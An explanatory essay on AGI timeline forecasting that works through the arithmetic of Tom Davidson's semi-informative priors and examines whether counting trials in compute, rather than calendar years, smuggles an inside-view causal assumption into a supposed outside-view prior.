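# The objection that compute-based AGI priors contain a hidden inside view

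## How a prior for AGI counts failed attempts

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human, at no higher cost. Building it has been a central aim of AI research since the field began, by the usual account, at a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth. Many forecasts of its arrival rest on views about how AI works, such as which problems remain, how fast systems are improving, and how much computation a mind needs. Other forecasters set such views aside at first. They treat the research so far as a run of failed attempts and estimate how much longer such a run is likely to last. This estimate is a prior, a probability that someone holds before considering a given body of evidence.

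Tom Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), develops a prior for AGI based on the number of failed attempts so far. Its result depends a good deal on what counts as an attempt. Counting years of research makes AGI look fairly distant, while counting increases in computation makes it look much closer. Critics object that choosing computation assumes a theory of what makes AI advance, which is the kind of assumption this prior was supposed to leave out. The objection concerns only this step, and most of the counting can be done by hand.

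### The isolation question

Suppose someone went into isolation in 1956. Once a year they receive a letter listing how much time, how many researchers and how much compute AI research has used, where compute is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to develop AI systems. The letter also reports whether AGI exists yet, and through 2021 the answer has always been no. What probability should this person give to AGI arriving by some later year?

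The person in Davidson's question is allowed to know that a serious scientific field has the explicit aim of building AGI, that science has produced many impressive technologies over the last few centuries, and that most relevant experts think AGI is feasible in principle. They are not allowed to know what AI systems can do or how they work, so they cannot judge how far the field has come. Davidson calls this an outside view, which is an estimate from similar past cases, as opposed to an inside view, which uses a model of how this particular case works.

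Davidson treats the probability as a starting point and recommends that anyone who trusts other evidence about AI adjust it accordingly. He chose 2036 as the target year so that he could compare his result with an estimate from 2016, when Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, put the chance of "transformative" AI within 20 years above 10%.

### Laplace's rule and the sunrise

The basic tool is the rule of succession, which Pierre-Simon Laplace set out in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814). If an event has happened k times in a row, and an observer knows nothing else about it, the probability that it will happen again is (k + 1)/(k + 2). Laplace applied the rule to sunrises. He took history to go back 5,000 years, or 1,826,213 days, and put the odds that the sun would rise the next day at 1,826,214 to one.

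*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) derives the formula from a particular way of representing ignorance. The derivation assumes that each day has the same unknown chance p of a sunrise, independently of the other days, and that every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely. For a given p, the probability of k sunrises in a row is p^k. Averaged over all values of p, this is 1/(k + 1). The same average for k + 1 sunrises is 1/(k + 2). Dividing the second average by the first gives the probability of one more sunrise after k of them, which is Laplace's rule.

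The rule can also be read as a plain success rate, calculated as if the observer had watched two extra days before the real ones began, one with a sunrise and one without.

Laplace immediately warned that the odds are far better for someone who understands why the sun rises, but many of his critics overlooked this. Rathmanner and Hutter mention a supposed counterexample in which the rule gives a ten-year-old child an 11/12 chance of living another year and an eighty-year-old man an 81/82 chance. The arithmetic is right, but people know a great deal about ageing that the rule can't take into account.

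AGI research went 64 years without success between 1956 and 2020, which counts as 64 failed attempts. The plain success rate is 0/64, which would rule AGI out for good. Laplace's rule adds two imaginary observations, one success and one failure, and so gives a 1/66 chance of AGI in the next year. The chance of continued failure over the 16 years to the end of 2036 is 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81, which simplifies to 65/81. The chance of AGI by then is therefore 16/81, or about 20%.

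The prior gives implausible results when applied from the beginning, even if its 20% figure may not look absurd alone. Before any observations, the rule gives a probability of 1/2, so the people at Dartmouth should have thought AGI as likely as not within a year, and 91% likely within ten. Someone in isolation could reject this without knowing how AI works, because they would know that ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year. The error persists because under Laplace's rule the only reason to doubt success next year is the record of failure. A person who already had other reasons for doubt in 1956 should therefore still be more doubtful in 2020 than the rule implies.

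The second fault Davidson found is that the rule's probability of AGI depends on how long an attempt is assumed to last, even when nothing about AI differs. The probability of AGI in the first ten years is 91% if an attempt lasts a year, 99% if it lasts a month, and 83% if it lasts two years.

### Four inputs and an update rule

Davidson keeps Laplace's method but lets four settings vary that the calculation above had fixed. He calls a unit of effort that might have produced AGI a "trial", and counts it as a failure if it did not.

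The first-trial probability is the chance of success on the first trial, which Laplace's rule sets at 1/2. The number of virtual successes determines how slowly the estimate falls as failures accumulate. They are called virtual because they are imaginary observations; Laplace's rule assumes one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. The start-time is the point from which failures begin to count, 1956 in the example. The trial unit is the quantity used to count trials. When common sense and comparison with other technologies guide these choices, and the only later update is on the failure to build AGI, Davidson calls the result a semi-informative prior.

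The rule for updating is

E(p) = 1/(N + n/s)

where E(p) is the probability that the next trial succeeds, 1/N is the first-trial probability, n is the number of failures so far and s is the number of virtual successes. With N = 2 and s = 1 it reduces to Laplace's rule, and 64 failures give 1/66 as before.

The formula is still a success rate. With s virtual successes, f virtual failures and n real failures, the share of successes is s/(s + f + n). Dividing top and bottom by s gives 1/((s + f)/s + n/s). The first-trial probability, 1/N, is the share of virtual observations that are successes, s/(s + f), so (s + f)/s is N. Davidson replaces Laplace's uniform distribution over p with the more general beta distribution, which can place most of its weight on small values.

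The number of virtual successes determines how far failures lower the estimate. *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), an explainer from the research group Epoch AI, compares two forecasters who both start at 1/100 and then see 100 failures. With one virtual success, the estimate falls to 1/200. With ten, it falls only to 1/110. Davidson finds the second update too small, since 100 failures in a row would have only about a 37% chance of happening if the true chance per trial were 1/100. A tenth of a virtual success would lower the estimate to 1/1,100, an update he finds much too large. He prefers values between 0.5 and 1 and mostly uses 1, which conveniently makes the chance of success within the first N − 1 trials exactly 50% when the starting estimate is 1/N.

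A lower first-trial probability also means that anyone learns less from failure. Davidson imagines a traveller in an unfamiliar country where the first ten days are dry. If the traveller began by giving rain a 1/2 chance each day, that estimate falls to 1/12, whereas a starting estimate of 1/50 falls only to 1/60.

### The calendar-year case

Davidson's central first-trial probability is 1/300 when each trial is one calendar year. He bases this on classes of past cases that resemble AGI in some respect. He considers the most relevant class to be ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build, and he conservatively estimates that these have a 25% chance of success within a century, which corresponds to 1/300. He gets about 1/170 from notable mathematical conjectures, which have better data but resemble AGI poorly. He calls all these arguments fairly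 weak, favours a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100, and thinks a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more.

With one virtual success, the chance that the next trial fails after n failures is (N + n − 1)/(N + n). Multiplying such terms over the next m trials cancels everything except the first numerator and the last denominator. The chance of at least one success is then

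m/(N − 1 + n + m)

With N = 300 and 64 failures by the end of 2020, the probability of AGI in the next 16 years is 16/(299 + 64 + 16) = 16/379, or 4.2%.

The 64 years of failure lowered the estimate by less than one percentage point. Without them it would have been 16/315, or 5.1%. Davidson concludes that failure to date is not strong evidence against AGI arriving soon. In his framework, anyone who assigns a very low probability to AGI by 2036 must either have expected, before research began, that it would take hundreds or thousands of years, or be using evidence that the framework excludes.

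Most of the other settings matter little. Halving the virtual successes to 0.5 gives a 3.6% chance of AGI by 2036, and raising them to ten gives 5.1%. Moving the start-time back to 1945, the year Davidson gives for the first digital computer, gives 4.1%, and moving it forward to 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to a brain's first became affordable, gives 4.8%. The first-trial probability matters far more. Setting it to 1/1,000 gives 1.5%, and setting it to 1/100 gives 8.9%.

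Davidson's simple model treats AI research as a series of identical trials, which he agrees is unrealistic. Taken literally, it makes the first year of research the most likely year for AGI to appear, which is hard to believe. So he also tried models in which AGI requires several independent achievements, while holding the chance of success in the first century at about 25%. Requiring two achievements raises the probability of AGI by 2036 from 4.2% to 5.4%, and requiring a hundred raises it to 6.9%, so even this fairly drastic change to the model less than doubles the estimate. The probability rises because these models make early success less likely and shift the difference to later decades. These figures don't assume that any particular number of the achievements has already been made, and a forecaster who thought that several were still missing would get a lower number.

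### Three units of effort

The annual letters contain more than the date, and a forecaster might want to use the rest. If twice as many people work on a problem this year as last year, it seems odd to count the two years as equal attempts. Davidson therefore works with three trial units:

- one calendar year of sustained AI research;
- a 1% increase in cumulative researcher-years, meaning all the years of work that AI researchers have put in so far;
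- a 1% increase in the largest amount of compute that anyone has used to develop a single AI system.

He counts percentage increases in researcher-years, so going from 1,000 to 1,010 counts as much as going from 100,000 to 101,000. He does this because he is unsure even of the order of magnitude of effort AGI requires. If each researcher-year had the same chance of success instead, exponential growth in the field would concentrate the probability of AGI in a short period.

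The size of the chunk makes no real difference, provided the forecaster adjusts the first-trial probability to match. In the calendar-year case, a first-trial probability of 1/300 puts the even-odds point at 299 years, or 3,588 months. Counting in months, there have been 768 failures and 192 trials remain, so the probability is again 192/(3,588 + 768 + 192), or 4.2%. This adjustment fixes the second fault in Laplace's rule. Changing the quantity used to define a trial, however, can change the result. Researchers and compute grow at their own rates, so a calendar year may contain many more trials than a forecaster counting in years had assumed.

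To get the researcher-year figure, Davidson first asks what growth in research effort the calendar-year estimate assumed. He settles on 4.3% a year, the average growth in the effective number of American researchers from 1930 to 2014, and sets the new first-trial probability so that a field growing at that rate would get the calendar-year results. AI research has grown faster. His preferred source found that the number of peer-reviewed AI papers rose by 11.4% a year over two decades, and he uses 11%. At that rate, each calendar year counts as roughly two and a half years of ordinary progress. As an approximation, the 64 past years become about 159 and the 16 future years about 40, and 40/(299 + 159 + 40) is 8%. Faster growth also adds past failures, but the extra future trials have a larger effect.

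Measuring trials in compute raises the figure further. Only systems that set a new record for compute produce trials, and a system that doubles the previous record counts as about 70. Davidson would have preferred to count all the compute used in AI research, but that total is harder to measure and forecast. Computation had been getting cheaper for decades when he wrote, and developers had recently begun to spend far more on their largest systems, so he expected a great many trials by 2036. His central result is 15%, an average of four versions of the compute model, with half the weight on a much later start-time.

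These are Davidson's probabilities of AGI by the end of 2036, as he gave them in 2021:

| Trial unit | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| 1% more cumulative researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| 1% more compute in the largest system | 2% | 15% | 22% |

These estimates count failures only up to the end of 2020 and use projections of research and computing from that time, so they are not current forecasts. Extending the count of failed years to the end of 2025 leaves 11 years to go and cuts the calendar-year figure to 11/379, or 2.9%. That figure does not account for what AI systems have learned to do since 2020.

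The dispute is about the gap in the central column. At Davidson's central values, measuring trials in compute instead of years nearly quadruples the chance of AGI, though the choice of unit hardly matters for a forecaster who starts with a very low first-trial probability. The person in isolation receives the same letters reporting the same failure either way. Epoch AI points out that compute trials implicitly assume that increases in training compute are a key driver of AI progress. Davidson openly says that he introduces the compute unit to incorporate that assumption. Critics ask how someone who has been in isolation since 1956 could be entitled to it.

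## What makes an estimate an outside view

Whether an outside view can include an assumption about compute depends on what "outside view" means, and forecasters have used the term in several ways. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky came up with the term after one of Kahneman's projects went badly wrong.

### The curriculum team

In 1976 Kahneman was working with a team he had assembled to write a course on judgment and decision making for Israeli high schools. After about a year of Friday meetings, they had a detailed outline, a couple of chapters and some trial lessons. In *Beware the 'inside view'*, Kahneman recalls asking everyone to write down privately how long it would take to finish a draft of the textbook. The answers ranged from a year and a half to two and a half years.

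He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curriculum development, about other teams that had built a curriculum from scratch. Fox said that about 40% of them had never finished. Those he could recall finishing had taken seven to ten years from the same stage. Even the longest estimate in the room was four and a half years shorter than the fastest of these. When Kahneman asked how their own team compared, Fox rated it slightly below average. They carried on anyway and finished eight years later. By then the education ministry had lost its enthusiasm, and nobody used the textbook.

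Fox's own written estimate had been in the same range as everyone else's, although only he knew the history. So a forecaster can know the relevant statistics and still take an inside view by not using them.

The team reached its inside view by simple extrapolation. It had a sketchy plan, knew how many chapters it needed, and projected from the time the first two had taken. Kahneman thinks this failed partly because the early chapters were easier and the team was most enthusiastic when writing them. The bigger problem was that no one could have listed in advance the divorces, illnesses and trouble with bureaucracies that would delay the work. Fox's figures already reflected such delays, because the other teams had suffered their own.

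Kahneman calls the figure from the class of similar cases a baseline prediction, meaning the prediction to make about a case when its category is all you know. If all you know about a woman is that she lives in New York City, the best guess at her height is the average for women there. A forecaster who then learns that her son is the starting centre of his high school basketball team should raise the guess. Kahneman's general argument for the outside view is that a forecast based on a well-chosen class will be roughly right. He doesn't offer the textbook project as evidence that the method works, and says that the accuracy of Fox's figures was surely a fluke.

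Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, applied the idea to organisations and blamed overoptimistic forecasts on the inside view because it "anchors predictions on plans and scenarios". The original definition of the outside view, which the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2021) quotes in *Taboo “Outside View”*, requires the forecaster to ignore the details of the case and not try to predict how it will unfold. The forecaster must instead use statistics on the outcomes of other cases, chosen because they resemble this one in relevant ways.

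### How the term widened

Davidson takes the term "outside view" from Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. The standard meaning is forming an estimate from similar previous cases, but Davidson includes any consideration that bears on when AGI will arrive without referring to specifics of how someone might develop it. Inside-view considerations rely on a particular account of how to build AGI, or on details of what AI researchers are doing. In a footnote, he concedes that his usage extends the standard meaning, though he considers the extension slight.

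The change is arguably more than slight, since it keeps the prohibition on reasoning about how the project will be done but drops the requirement to use evidence from other projects. The number of AI researchers now qualifies, for example, purely because it involves no account of how to build AGI. But it is a fact about AI research itself, whereas Fox's figures were facts about other people's projects.

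Davidson's method comes closer to the original kind of outside view when he sets the first-trial probability by looking at other technologies, but even there he has few statistics. His 25% chance that a serious field achieves an ambitious aim within a century is a judgment. He suggests that future research list such aims and count how often fields achieve them.

Davidson also intends the framework for projects that have no close precedents. He thinks a forecaster shouldn't use it if many closely similar projects have all taken about the same time. Fox described more or less that situation in Kahneman's standard example of an outside view, so Davidson would recommend a different method there.

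*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a survey from the research organisation RAND, classes Davidson's method as an outside view, as does a 2025 paper from Google DeepMind. That classification is correct in Davidson's own sense of the term, but it doesn't show that the method deserves the trust people place in forecasts like Fox's.

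### Kokotajlo's case against the label

Kokotajlo thinks the term "outside view" has stretched so far that people should stop using it. From memory of hundreds of conversations, he lists things he has heard people call an outside view, including forecasting from a reference class (a set of similar past cases), extrapolating a trend, averaging several methods, correcting for a suspected bias, deferring to a large group of experts, distrusting ideas that sound weird, and stating a prior that comes from raw intuition. His list of inside views includes detailed models, models of any kind, deference to a trusted few, and expertise in the subject.

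The lists overlap. Extrapolating a trend counts as an outside view, but extrapolating a trend and arguing for the choice of that trend counts as an inside view. A forecaster could apparently move from one list to the other just by explaining their choice. Kokotajlo gives the example of someone who rejects a forecast that extrapolates compute because they don't share the "inside view that compute is the main driver of AI progress". A well-known model by Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy appears on both lists. Cotra used it to estimate how much compute it might take to train a transformative AI system and when someone could afford that much.

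Kokotajlo also thinks that calling other methods "outside views" gives them undeserved credibility, because forecasting from reference classes has research behind it. For example, someone who suspects that people are biased towards early dates may move their own estimate later by an amount chosen by intuition, and call the result an outside view. Kokotajlo guesses that only about a fifth of uses of the term involve a reference class. The loose usage continues in *My AI Opinions*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, where the writer leaves some room for very late dates because of an "Outside View argument", meaning that some smart people disagree.

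Kokotajlo opens by recalling that someone told him any attempt to understand an AGI takeoff (the period in which AI becomes far more capable) must use outside-view considerations, since no one has ever seen one. He thought this was exactly backwards, because an outside view would work much better with many past takeoffs to learn from. They were using different senses of the term. A lack of precedents is a good reason to distrust detailed stories about what will happen, but it also leaves a forecaster with no statistics to use instead.

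Davidson does fairly well by Kokotajlo's standard. Kokotajlo mentions Davidson's reference classes for transformative AI as a case where someone, when pressed, does have a class and a dataset to show.

Some readers defended the term in reviews below Kokotajlo's post. One pointed out that people also misuse "truth" and "entropy", and suggested asking vague speakers what they mean instead of banning the word. Another argued that the methods on each list do have something in common. On this reviewer's account, people use the outside methods to look for patterns and the general shape of things, and the inside methods to examine mechanisms and make specific claims about how things work. Kokotajlo grants that the methods on each list may have something in common, but he sees no good evidence that it affects how much anyone should trust them.

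The distinction between patterns and mechanisms seems real, and it is close to the one Davidson draws. But the reader who proposed it also said it doesn't imply that outside views are better or have scientific support. Anyone who uses "outside view" this way needs a separate argument for trusting the estimate.

### One case, many classes

Going back to the original definition wouldn't remove all the difficulty, because the forecaster still has to choose a class. A fifty-year-old smoker who runs marathons belongs with fifty-year-olds, with smokers and with marathon runners, and a different share of each group will live to eighty. The statistics don't determine which share is this person's chance. Philosophers call this the reference class problem.

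The philosopher Alan Hájek, who also reviewed Davidson's report, argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007) that versions of the reference class problem arise for many accounts of probability, including some that treat a probability as a degree of belief. People often treat it as a problem only for those who define probability as the frequency of an outcome within a class. One response is that every probability is relative to a description, so a person has one chance of reaching eighty given that they smoke and another given that they run. Hájek accepts this as an answer to what the probabilities are, but it leaves open the practical question of which one a person should act on.

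Narrowing the reference class eventually stops helping, because each further detail removes cases, and a full description of the smoker fits nobody else. An insurer has many customers, and *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) argues that making many predictions at once eases the problem. The paper also says that purely statistical tools can't solve it for an individual case, and the arrival of AGI is an individual case.

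Davidson's figures show how much the choice of reference class can matter. The class he considers most relevant led to the 4.2% chance of AGI by 2036. If he had used mathematical conjectures instead, the same formula would have given 16/(169 + 64 + 16), or 6.4%. He recommends estimating a figure for each relevant class and then weighting the classes, perhaps informally. This is sensible, but the weights depend on the forecaster's judgment of how relevant each class is, which can't be derived from the classes themselves.

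Judging relevance also requires some beliefs about causes. Kahneman's team met on Friday afternoons, but Fox compared it with other teams writing a curriculum from scratch rather than with other groups that met on Fridays, because the kind of task plausibly affects how long the work takes and the meeting day doesn't. This belief is much less than a model of how the textbook would get written, but every reference class needs a few like it, so no outside view is entirely free of causal beliefs.

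Whether a fact is specific to the case also depends on which reference class the forecaster chooses. Kahneman treats the basketball-playing son as information about one particular woman, which calls for an adjustment to the baseline. A forecaster could instead start from the average height of mothers of high school basketball centres, if someone had measured it, and then the son would be part of the baseline.

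### Three tests

People who call an estimate an outside view may be claiming any of three things about it, each of which suggests a test:

- Similar cases: does the estimate rest on what happened in similar past cases?
- No causal model: does it avoid relying on an account of how this particular case works?
- No peeking: could someone have made it without evidence from the case itself?

The no-peeking test has to allow some knowledge of the case. A forecaster must know enough to put the case in a class, and a forecast of when something will happen usually assumes that it hasn't happened yet. Fox had to know that the team was writing a curriculum, and roughly how far along they were, before he could think of comparable teams.

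| Estimate | Similar cases | No causal model | No peeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox's figures for other curriculum teams | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| The team's plan for finishing the textbook | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| The pace of the first two chapters, extended to the rest | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| AGI arrives once brain-sized computation is affordable | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| A date for AGI from a poll of AI researchers | Fail | Arguable | Fail |

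Fox's figures meet every criterion, so they are useful for teaching the idea but a poor guide to harder cases. His remark that the team was a bit below average doesn't meet them all, because he had to look at the team to make it.

Estimating when a book will be finished by extending the pace of its first two chapters requires almost no theory. The same calculation would work for laying bricks, and it doesn't require explaining why the writing took as long as it did. Kahneman still counts the estimate as part of the inside view because all the information came from the project itself. A reader who equates outside views with patterns and inside views with mechanisms would have to classify it as an outside view.

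Suppose someone estimates how much computation a human brain performs, works out when a computer of that power will become affordable, and predicts AGI for about that date. They need to know about nerve cells and the price of computing, but they don't need any results from AI research and could make the forecast even if they had been isolated from the field since 1956. Yet the forecast depends heavily on the causal claim that a lack of computation is the main thing holding AGI back. Davidson classifies estimates of the compute AGI requires as inside views, so in this case he gives more weight to the forecast's reliance on a causal model than to its independence from AI research.

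A defender of this forecast might count the brain as a similar past case, since it is a physical system that became intelligent. Kokotajlo, crediting the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, would call that an analogy, because a reference class needs a larger sample and a closer resemblance. The brain is a single example, and no research project produced it.

A poll of AI researchers is harder to classify. Someone can adopt the average answer without having a model of AI, but the researchers presumably have models and have certainly seen the evidence, so that person relies on both indirectly. The poll could pass the similar-cases test if someone had checked how often experts in other fields were right about comparable breakthroughs, but then the outside view would be that track record, applied to the poll.

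Davidson's calendar-year estimate comes fairly close to passing all three tests. Its first-trial probability draws on past cases, though they are only loosely similar. It assumes that every year has the same unknown chance of success, which requires very little theory about AI. The only facts it uses from AI research are the year the field began and that no one has succeeded yet. A strict reading of the no-peeking test would exclude the failed years, but excluding them would raise the estimate only slightly.

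## The charge, premise by premise

Written out in steps, the objection to counting trials in compute looks like this:

1. An outside-view prior may not rest on a model of how AGI comes about.
2. Counting trials in compute makes sense only if more compute brings AGI nearer.
3. The claim that more compute brings AGI nearer is a model of how AGI comes about.
4. So a prior that counts trials in compute is not a neutral outside view.

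This argument is a reconstruction. Several critics have made parts of it or raised related complaints, and much of the rest comes from Davidson's own definitions and footnotes.

If the argument succeeds, someone with no opinion about how AI works has no particular reason to adopt the compute-based estimate as a starting point. The argument doesn't show that the estimate is too high or that compute is a poor guide to AI progress, since a forecast can rest on an inside view and still be good.

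The argument is valid, so anyone who wants to keep both the compute unit and the outside-view label has to reject a premise. Davidson can't easily reject the ban on models, because it follows from his own definition of an inside view. But an absolute ban would rule out every version of the framework. Epoch AI describes the whole framework as assuming "a model of AGI development" because it treats research as a sequence of trials, and it does so whatever the unit. For any version to count as an outside view, "model" has to mean a substantive claim about what causes AGI to arrive, not just a rule for counting.

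### A clock or a cause

A defender might say that compute doesn't need to cause anything. Suppose that general progress in computer science brings AGI nearer, and that the compute used by the largest AI systems happens to grow at a matching pace. Someone could then count trials in compute and get sensible answers even if compute contributed nothing, just as a cook can use a clock to tell when dinner will be ready. Such a unit would pass the no-causal-model test.

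Davidson's forecast, however, assumes a large, deliberate increase in spending on compute. GPT-3, the language model he uses as the 2020 record for compute, cost about $4.6 million to train. He considers two possible costs for the largest training run by 2036, $100 million and $100 billion. The second is more than 20,000 times the cost of GPT-3. If compute only tracked progress toward AGI, as a clock tracks time, buying more of it would not bring AGI closer. The extra spending adds real attempts to build AGI only if compute helps produce that progress.

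In an earlier draft, Davidson used a 1% fall in the price of compute as the unit, which is more like a clock. He later preferred the compute used in the largest system because it reflects expected growth in spending as well as price, and so is more informative. That is a good reason if one already thinks spending matters.

In any case, Davidson presents compute as a cause. He starts from an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe how research produces technological progress, and puts compute where Jones had researchers:

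dA/dt = δ × (dC/dt) × A^φ

Here A is the level of AI technology, C is the largest amount of compute anyone has used to develop an AI system, and δ is a constant. The exponent φ is positive if earlier progress makes later progress easier and negative if it makes later progress harder. Davidson says that in this model an increase in A "is caused by" an increase in C.

His rule of counting percentage increases follows from this equation. If φ is below 1, dividing both sides by A^φ and integrating over time gives A = kC^m, where k is a constant and m = 1/(1 − φ). A 1% rise in compute then always improves the technology by a fixed percentage. With φ = 0.5, for example, m is 2 and the improvement is 2.01%. Davidson also assumes that each 1% improvement in the technology has the same unknown chance of producing AGI, so each 1% rise in compute must also have the same chance of producing it. He works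 through these steps for researcher-years, and they are the same for compute.

The historical support for the condition that φ is below 1 comes from the growth in researchers. During the twentieth century the number of researchers grew exponentially while technology improved at a roughly constant rate. If φ had been 1 or more, progress should have sped up. This gives the researcher-year unit some support from similar past cases. Davidson applies the same condition to compute without a comparable record of fields that advanced in step with their largest computations. Someone could try to compile that record, perhaps starting with weather forecasting, but until then the compute unit fails the similar-cases test.

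The assumption that compute is a key driver of AI progress doesn't do well on the no-peeking test either. Davidson cites "The Bitter Lesson", an essay by the AI researcher Richard Sutton, and an OpenAI paper on scaling laws for language models as examples of people holding this view. A person isolated since 1956 might have guessed that compute would matter a lot, but not for these reasons.

### Four strengths of assumption

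Counting trials in compute requires a causal claim, but not every causal claim is a model. Fox had to believe that the kind of book affects how long it takes to write, but that belief is not a model of writing. Whether the objection succeeds depends on how much a forecaster must believe in order to count trials in compute.

**Compute is relevant.** The weakest assumption is that more compute makes AGI likelier, other things being equal. Someone in 1956 could have accepted this as common sense, since AI programs run on computers and a faster computer can do more. It is no more a model than Fox's belief is. If the compute unit required only this assumption, the third premise would be false and the objection would fail.

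A forecaster can't count trials just by knowing that compute is relevant to AGI. Funding and electricity are relevant too, but that doesn't determine how much of either makes one trial. Going from 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP might matter as much as going from 10^23 to 10^24, or far less, or not at all.

**Equal percentage rises count equally.** Davidson fills this gap by giving every 1% rise in the record the same unknown chance of producing AGI. He starts counting from the compute that one dollar would have bought in 1956. On the figures in his main text, the record had doubled about 59 times by the time of GPT-3, and the first doubling, from one dollar's worth to two, counts as much as the last.

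The best defence of this rule is that it expresses ignorance, which is also Davidson's reason for counting researcher-years in percentages. But anyone who asks how much compute AGI requires already assumes that some amount would be enough, at least with the research that accompanies it. Davidson also says the rule embodies the idea that each doubling leads to a similar amount of qualitative progress, which is a claim about AI even if the person making it is very uncertain.

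Ignorance can't justify a definition that counts only systems that break the compute record and excludes a thousand experiments at half the record size. Davidson acknowledges that this definition "embraces the specific hypothesis" that raising the maximum compute used on individual systems is what drives progress towards AGI. He calls the hypothesis interesting to consider.

**Compute has a known exchange rate with research.** One of Davidson's methods derives the first-trial probability for compute from the one he had already chosen for researcher-years. This requires an exchange rate, X, the number of doublings of compute equivalent to one doubling of cumulative researcher-years. He estimates X from an OpenAI study of ImageNet, a test of image recognition. Over seven years, better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 44, or about 5.5 halvings. If the field's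 cumulative researcher-years grew by 11% a year, they roughly doubled in that time. One doubling of research would then be equivalent to about 5.5 doublings of compute, and he settles on X = 5.

In a footnote, Davidson explains what X means if technology depends on research and compute through the formula A = R^α × C^β, where R is cumulative researcher-years. He gives X as β/α, but this seems to be a slip. Doubling research multiplies A by 2^α, and X doublings of compute multiply it by 2^(βX), so the two are equal when X is α/β. He also attaches a condition that matters more than the slip. Research and compute must substitute for each other as the formula implies, which keeps X the same however much of each there is. If they don't, he says, X depends on the absolute amounts and the definition is ill-posed. This would happen, for instance, if researchers with very little compute soon ran out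 of useful things to do.

**The likely amount is known.** The most demanding assumption concerns how much compute AGI is likely to need. Davidson uses three biological anchors, which are estimates of that amount based on the brain, a human lifetime or evolution. He starts from his colleague Joseph Carlsmith's estimate that matching the brain's performance would take about 10^15 FLOP per second.

- Running such a system for two weeks, to find and fix its faults, takes about 10^21 FLOP. On this hypothesis, AGI has no chance of arriving before the record reaches that level.
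- Running it for the first 30 years of a human life takes about 10^24 FLOP. On this hypothesis, AGI is 50% likely by then.
- Repeating the computation in the nervous systems of animals throughout evolution takes about 10^41 FLOP, by Cotra's estimate. On this hypothesis, AGI is 50% likely by then.

The last two are 17 orders of magnitude apart, and Davidson says he doesn't literally believe any of the three. Still, each is a claim about how much compute it takes to produce a mind, which is much stronger than claiming that compute is relevant.

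These are the results when each assumption faces the three tests:

| Assumption | Similar cases | No causal model | No peeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| More compute makes AGI likelier | Arguable | Pass | Pass |
| Every 1% rise in the record has the same chance | Fail | Fail | Arguable |
| Five doublings of compute are worth one of research | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Biology shows roughly how much compute AGI needs | Fail | Fail | Pass |

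Counting in units of compute therefore requires assumptions that are themselves models of how AGI comes about, because the assumption that would suit an outside view is too weak to count with. The objection succeeds against Davidson's prior, but it gives no reason to leave the compute figures out of the annual letters.

### Davidson's own rules

An appendix to Davidson's report sets out which evidence the person in isolation may use. They may use past trends and future projections for the compute used to develop AI systems, but not comparisons between AI systems and the brain or estimates of the computation required to develop AGI.

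So the person is allowed to know how much compute AI developers have used but not how much they need to build AGI. These rules are consistent, since someone can know the first without knowing the second. But the compute used so far is a reason to expect AGI soon only if adding compute leads to AGI, and nothing on the permitted list establishes that it does.

Davidson then goes beyond the list. By his own account, none of the four versions of the model behind his central compute result, 15%, keeps strictly to the rules. Three use the biological estimates, which he says depart "somewhat from the spirit of the report". The fourth uses the exchange rate, and he concedes in a footnote that his method of estimating it is "not strictly allowed", because the project excludes knowledge of the specifics of AI research.

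The exchange-rate version stays connected to past cases. Davidson derives its first-trial probability, by way of researcher-years, from the 1/300 for calendar years, which he reached by considering other ambitious technologies. In the biological versions he calculates the first-trial probability afresh, without using those technologies. He also gives half the weight to versions that start counting failures late, and he justifies this with another assumption about compute, since he finds the two-week hypothesis plausible "conditional on compute being an important driver of AI progress".

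Davidson included the biological versions because their results were broadly similar to those of his other method, which seemed to make the findings more robust. The agreement is some reassurance about the first-trial probability, since the methods derive it differently, but it is not evidence for the compute unit, because all four versions use that unit.

The permitted evidence may also contain information about AI progress, since someone given only the input figures could infer from them that AI was going well. Davidson notes that investment will probably depend somewhat on what AI systems can do, and that a $100 billion training run is plausible only if earlier investments show promising and profitable results. Forecasting spending on that scale therefore involves forecasting success. He also notes that the recent rapid growth in the number of researchers is evidence of impressive progress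 that his models don't represent.

Davidson justifies his broad use of "outside view" by saying that his considerations bear on the timing of AGI mainly because they suggest comparisons with earlier technologies. That fairly describes the calendar-year estimate and the researcher-year estimate, which compares the growth of AI research with the growth of research in general. But the idea that compute drives AI progress doesn't suggest an earlier technology to compare AGI with, so his reason for the label doesn't apply to the compute-based estimate.

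### Adding a line to the letters

Davidson offers an answer to most of this in one sentence of a footnote. He suggests that the supposition about compute can be understood as "extending the stock of knowledge" available to the project. In the story, the person in isolation would also read in a letter that compute has turned out to be a key driver of progress in AI.

AI was hardly a serious scientific field in 1956 and might have been a passing fad, so he also imagines telling the person that it would become a serious field and keep AGI as a central aim. He treats the ImageNet result the same way, but says he uses it only to "lightly anchor" the relative importance of compute and research, not to forecast AGI directly.

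But these additions aren't equally harmless. Knowing that AI became a serious field helps the person choose a reference class, just as Fox had to know that his team was writing a curriculum to choose his. Knowing that compute drives progress helps them decide what brings AGI about, and people normally reach that kind of conclusion by studying AI systems. The isolated person has therefore been given the main result of someone else's model without building one themselves.

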